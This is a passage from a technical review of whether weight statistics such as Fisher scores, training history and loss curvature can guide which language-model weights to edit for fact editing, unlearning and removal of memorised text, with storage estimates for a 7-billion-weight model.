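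None of these experiments compared the stability of weights inside a circuit with that of weights outside it. A small weight-sparse model would be a good place to make this comparison. Researchers could save checkpoints during training, find circuits for several tasks, and ablate each edge in the full model to guard against the problem Drori described. They could then measure whether the edges that passed this test had settled earlier or fluctuated less than other non-zero weights in the same matrix.

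The comparison would have to match weights by final size, because the training method keeps only the largest weights at each step. It would also need many tasks, because only a very large difference would be detectable in a circuit with nine edges.

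## Can these statistics choose which weights to edit?

Editing a trained model can mean changing some of its weights, protecting them while others change, or removing them. A score can suit one of these jobs and fail at another. Removing a super weight can ruin a language model, so super weights need protecting. But when Subramanian and colleagues trained only the weights they had identified as super weights, OLMo-1B's accuracy fell to chance level. The Fisher score can help choose which weights to protect or which to change, depending on the data used to compute it. Elastic weight consolidation computes it on an old task to find weights to hold in place, while the experiments on Qwen3-1.7B in the sixth section computed it on the new task to find weights to train.

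In practical work, researchers usually find the components behind a behaviour first and then alter them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers under this scheme.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether locating a fact helps with editing it. The study used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that the model completed correctly.

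They located each fact by causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model. In the first, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second, random noise added to the subject's embeddings lowers this to 0.001. The third repeats the noisy run but restores the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers to 0.462, restoring those activations has reversed half the drop, and the tracing effect is 0.5.

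Hase and colleagues then edited each fact at nine different layers. Their main editing method, ROME, adds a single pattern to one down-projection matrix. The aim was a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, and they measured success by

rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

Rewrite scores generally did not rise with tracing effects, as they would have if the layer that holds a fact were the best place to edit it. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

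Part of this is a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so most of the variation must come from that layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of the remaining 41.5%. Tracing helped most in an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as causal tracing.

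They suggest this is because every layer adds to a running total that later layers read, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They tested only short English facts in models of up to 6 billion weights, so results might differ for other kinds of behaviour.

A successful edit is also poor evidence that the edited location was special. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) picked the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. A simple edit to those heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads usually did little. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the layers. When they then tried 24 random heads one at a time,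 five worked as well as that fine-tuning, and none of the five had stood out in the original search.

### Overriding an answer or erasing it

Location may matter more for removing information than for overriding it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They compared the components found by causal tracing with the feed-forward layers that look up a fact before later layers turn it into an answer. For athletes and their sports, they identified the lookup layers as those over which a simple classifier's accuracy at predicting the sport from the activations rose sharply.

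Fine-tuning the components identified by causal tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' findings. Fine-tuning the same number of weights in the lookup layers produced edits that lasted better. The old answers came back less often when Guo and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions, or when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half.

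None of these experiments could be checked against the correct weights, because nobody knows which weights hold a fact in an ordinary model. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which the correct weights are known. They split the profiles of 1,200 fictional people into six groups and continued training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights on the profiles and ordinary text. Each group had its own random 5% of the eligible weights, and its profiles could update only those. Ordinary text updated all the weights. Three of the groups supplied the information to forget, so the correct targets were a known 15% of the eligible weights.

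To test whether an unlearning method had changed the right weights, Boglioni and colleagues calculated the probability that a random weight from the correct 15% had a higher change score than a random weight from elsewhere. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance. They scored change by how far each weight moved, whether it reversed its earlier change, and how its movement compared with that in a control model, and they kept each method's best result. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the most precise existing method, reached 0.515, while a comparison method that was told which weights were correct reached 0.915. Yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as the comparison method.

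The two methods differed more under attack. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on other personal data and then made 200 attempts to extract the forgotten addresses. The method that had been told which weights stored the information leaked the fewest addresses, but it and SimNPO protected numerical fields, such as phone numbers, equally well. Editing the right weights helped with some kinds of information, at least in models where the experimenters had confined that information to certain weights, though ordinary training may spread it more widely.

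How far a weight moves during unlearning is a form of fine-tuning change, one of the five stability measures in the first section. In these models, it was almost no help in finding the weights that held the information. Anyone could also test displacement on the same models by comparing how far each weight moved during training on the profiles with the published list of weights that received them. Under Adam, most regularly used weights take steps of similar length, so any difference may be small.

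### Removing memorised text using earlier checkpoints

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of training history as a guide to editing. It used 64 passages that each Pythia model had memorised, meaning that after reading 32 tokens the model should produce the next 32 exactly. Half of the continuations occurred more than five times in the training data, and the rest occurred five times or fewer. Another 64 passages that the model had not memorised served as controls.

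At each of 33 checkpoints, they simulated a training step that included these passages and calculated, for every weight and passage,

influence = (gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the step) × (movement caused by the passage)

A negative influence means the movement helped the model learn the passage. This is the same kind of calculation as Loss Change Allocation in the fourth section, but limited to one passage's contribution. Eichin and colleagues added up the influences over the 64 memorised passages and all the checkpoints up to a chosen step. Then they set the weights with the most negative totals to zero in the finished model.

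It helps to see what this score rewards. If a passage's gradient g hardly changes during the step, its influence under Adam has the same form as the credit from noise in the fourth section, with the sign reversed:

influence ≈ −k g² / √v

Here v is the squared-gradient accumulator, and k depends mainly on the learning rate. A weight therefore ranks highly if its gradients on the memorised passages are large compared with its usual gradients, regardless of how much it moved during training.

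In Pythia-1B, scores from the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps were enough to choose an effective set of weights to zero. Zeroing 0.02% of the weights outside the embeddings, or about 160,000, left almost none of the 64 passages extractable. With scores from later in training, zeroing 0.002%, or about 16,000 weights, was enough. The largest removals damaged the model generally, but the smaller ones changed the loss on the control passages by less than 0.1, a rise in perplexity of at most about 10%. Eichin and colleagues report that the approach also worked in the other models they tried, which had up to 2.8 billion weights. They compared it with a random mask of the same size, but show the results for that mask only in plots.

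The input embeddings were an exception. They had some of the largest influence scores, yet zeroing them damaged the control passages as fast as the memorised ones, so editing weights that move a lot in response to a passage does not always remove that passage without damaging others.

Zeroing one attention head in the first layer of Pythia-1B had a similar effect to editing the selected weights, but did more damage. It left only six of the 64 passages extractable and raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25. No single head had this effect in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

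These results are promising, but Eichin and colleagues chose the weights using the same 64 passages on which they tested the removal, so it is unclear whether other memorised text would disappear too. They also don't report a comparison with magnitude or Fisher scores. Another problem is that exact reproduction of 32 tokens is easy to disrupt. If a small disturbance left each token with a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the model would still reproduce about 19% of the passages. Even before any removal, it failed to reproduce between 10% and 20% of the passages listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

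Earlier checkpoints could be useful because the gradient of a passage nearly vanishes once the model has memorised it. The slope of a token's loss with respect to the correct answer's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.999, this slope falls from 0.5 to 0.001, and its square becomes 250,000 times smaller. Adding up influences from earlier in training captures how the weights responded while the model was still learning. Eichin and colleagues didn't compare their totals with influences computed from the finished model alone, so they didn't isolate this advantage.

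Their measurements also show that updates from the rest of the training data tended to undo what the model had learned from the frequently repeated passages, and that repetition restored it. Opposing updates like these can leave a weight nearly still, so it could look settled while training is still pushing it in both directions. The weight's trajectory doesn't show which text is responsible for either push.

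### Removing the flattest directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed memorised text without a list of passages to target. They used K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher information for a whole weight matrix. For one token, a weight's gradient is the signal entering the weight times the slope of the loss at its output. K-FAC treats these two factors as independent, so it estimates the average squared gradient by multiplying the average squares of the two factors.

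This makes the calculation manageable. For a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 weights, the size used in OLMo-2-7B, K-FAC needs about 138 million numbers, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁵ for the full Fisher information.

Merullo and colleagues edited two feed-forward matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2-7B. They split each matrix into directions, each pairing a pattern of inputs with a pattern of output slopes. They kept enough of the highest-curvature directions to account for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. The table compares how much memorised text the model could still reproduce exactly after this edit and after two other methods.

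| Method | Training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Remove low-curvature directions | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Remove each matrix's weakest patterns | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet, a trained mask on single weights | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet learned its mask from a set of memorised passages. It worked on similar passages but left most of the quotations, which it was not trained to remove. This makes it better suited to deleting only particular passages than to stopping all recitation.

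Removing the weakest patterns requires no data, yet it did about as well as using curvature. Curvature had a clearer advantage on the quotations in the 1-billion-weight model, which could still reproduce 27.7% of them after curvature-based editing, compared with 39.6% after removing the weakest patterns. Merullo and colleagues needed some memorised passages to decide which layers to edit, but not to rank the directions within them.

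The low-curvature directions mattered for some tasks. After the edit, the 7-billion-weight model kept 95% to 106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on recalling facts without a source text and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one problem, it correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts fell the most. Accuracy on naming companies' chief executives dropped by 78%, while accuracy on facts such as a country's largest city hardly changed.

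So low average curvature was useful for removing recitation, but it did not reliably identify which parts of the model could be removed safely.

### Why pooled statistics can't find one fact

Memorised text depends on *low*-curvature directions, even though disturbing a memorised passage tends to raise its loss sharply. Merullo and colleagues' explanation is that each passage has its own steep directions, and averaging over many passages hides them.

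Suppose one weight has a curvature of 100 for a single passage in a million and 0 for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every passage. Their average curvatures are 0.0001 and 1, so the first weight looks 10,000 times less important than the second, although it is 100 times more important for that one passage.

A statistic pooled over all the training data also gives each weight only one number, whatever the editor wants to change. It produces the same ranking for deleting a phone number as for correcting the capital of France, and that ranking can't be right for both unless they depend on the same weights. Displacement, late fluctuation, settling time and sign persistence during ordinary training all have this problem, as does Adam's accumulator. They might help an editor avoid weights that many behaviours share, but choosing which weights to edit requires comparing the target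 behaviour with everything else.

### Comparing the target with everything else

Selective synaptic dampening makes this comparison with Fisher scores. It computes one score on the data to forget and another on the data to keep, and selects a weight if

(Fisher score on the data to forget) / (Fisher score on the data to keep) ≥ threshold

It then shrinks the selected weights towards zero. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) also describes a variant that divides each ratio by the largest ratio in the same layer.

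In the pooled example, the specialised weight scores 100 on its passage and 0.0001 on average, a ratio of one million. The shared weight's ratio is 1, so comparing the ratios identifies the specialised weight, which pooling had hidden.

The ratio also passes the rescaling test from the third section, because rescaling a neuron changes both of a weight's Fisher scores by the same factor.

*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes a version for deleting a single record. It selects weights whose importance for that record is more than ten times their average importance over all the data. It then divides each selected weight by the ratio of the two, which reduces the weight by more than 90%. If A's importance is 40 for the record and 2 on average, the ratio is 20, and A shrinks from 0.80 to 0.04.

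Such a large change goes well beyond the small movements a Fisher score describes. A weight could also have a high ratio because both scores are tiny, and dividing one by the other then mostly amplifies noise. If the model has memorised the record thoroughly, its gradients on that record may be too small to show which weights matter. Boglioni and colleagues built models that would be well suited to checking whether the ratio finds the right weights, but they didn't test this method.

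The same 2026 evaluation includes another method that uses the Fisher score to *protect* weights. For a dataset of n records, it changes each weight by

change = (gradient on the record − average gradient) / ((n − 1)(F + 0.01))

where F is the average squared gradient over all the data. The method approximates how the weights would differ if training had never included the record. Suppose there are 1,001 records, the average gradient is 0 and the record's gradient is 2 for both A and D. With the Fisher scores from the third section, A (F = 4) moves by 0.0005 and D (F = 0.04) by 0.04. A high score on the target makes dampening more likely to remove a weight, while a high score on all the data makes this method leave it nearly alone.

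A comparison can use expert activity instead of gradients. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked two models the same factual questions in many languages. For each question, they looked for experts that were more active in the languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it failed. They excluded experts that were highly active for many different questions, and subtracted each expert's average activity in each language.

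Switching off about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts removed the correct answer in over 40% of cases. This is a substantial effect for 0.3% of the experts, but the correct answer remained in more than half of cases, which Bandarkar and colleagues take as a sign that the models store facts redundantly. The method also narrows the search without identifying individual weights, since 20 experts contain about 90 million weights in the smaller model and 350 million in the larger one.

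### Choosing what to fine-tune

For fine-tuning, the editor needs to know which weights would still benefit from more training. In *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026) try to identify these weights from changes in their Fisher scores. Their method, FisherAdapTune, starts by training every group of weights and freezes a group when its distribution of scores stops changing.

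At regular intervals, the method makes a histogram of the logarithms of the Fisher scores in each group. It then measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between the new histogram p and the previous one q:

distance = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m))

Here m is the average of the two histograms, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The distance is 0 if the histograms are identical. A group becomes a candidate for freezing when its distance is low, whether its Fisher scores are high or low.

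The layers settled at different rates. In a small image-segmentation model, the average distance was 11 times larger in the fastest-changing layers than in the nearly stationary ones, and the gap appeared within about 5,000 steps. In an image-classification model, the input and output layers stayed trainable the longest.

Rostami and colleagues compared FisherAdapTune with other methods on a collection of image-classification tasks. It had the highest average accuracy and trained fewer weights on average than full fine-tuning. On segmentation, it was competitive on familiar data and did better on unfamiliar data in several settings. As with the freezing methods in the fifth section, we would need to compare it with random freezing to judge the score itself.

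The histogram also doesn't record which weight has which score. If A and D swapped Fisher scores, the distance would be zero, even though the network's sensitivity to each would have changed a hundredfold. The method can therefore help decide when to stop training a group, but it can't identify which weights within the group matter.

### Data and storage for a 7-billion-weight model

To choose weights by their training history, an editor needs checkpoints, examples of the behaviour to change and ordinary text for comparison. Some scores also need the optimiser's state. The table gives the storage needed for 7 billion weights, assuming 2 bytes per bfloat16 weight and 4 bytes per 32-bit number.

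| Information kept | Storage |
|---|---|
| One copy of the weights in bfloat16 | 14 GB |
| The sign of every initial weight | 0.9 GB |
| Adam's squared-gradient accumulator | 28 GB |
| Running mean and mean square, for late fluctuation | 56 GB |
| Fisher scores for a target and for ordinary text | 56 GB |
| 32-bit weights and both of Adam's averages | 84 GB |
| 33 checkpoints in bfloat16, weights only | 462 GB |
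| 33 checkpoints with 32-bit weights and both averages | 2.8 TB |

A laboratory that trains such a model has ample resources for any of these. The running statistics take less space than a single full checkpoint, but a developer has to collect them during training. Saving separate scores for each of 64 passages would take another 1.8 TB, which the developer can avoid by adding the scores up as they are computed.

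Public models supply only part of this. OLMo and Pythia both come with checkpoints and training data, which makes them the usual choice for such experiments. Pythia's checkpoints don't include the optimiser's state, so Eichin and colleagues had to estimate the accumulator. They computed separate gradients for N = 256 training sequences and used

v ≈ (average gradient)² − s²/N + s²/B

where s² is the variance of the gradient between sequences and B = 1,024 is the number of sequences in one of Pythia's training batches. If the difference between the first two terms is negative, they replace it with zero. The second term corrects for noise in the estimated average, and the third adds the noise that remains in a full training batch. Eichin and colleagues estimate that this makes an error of about 4% in Adam's steps if the noise follows a bell curve.

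An editor who only wants Fisher scores can skip this reconstruction and average the squares of the separate gradients directly. Computing the influence score requires the accumulator because it involves simulating Adam's steps.

The influence score also takes more computation than you would expect from the storage figures. Eichin and colleagues averaged each passage's gradient over 100 points along every simulated step, which required about 211,000 gradients for 64 passages and 33 checkpoints. They left out Pythia's 12-billion-weight model because of the computation required. If the gradient hardly changes within a step, one gradient per passage and checkpoint, or 2,112 in total, would give nearly the same ranking.
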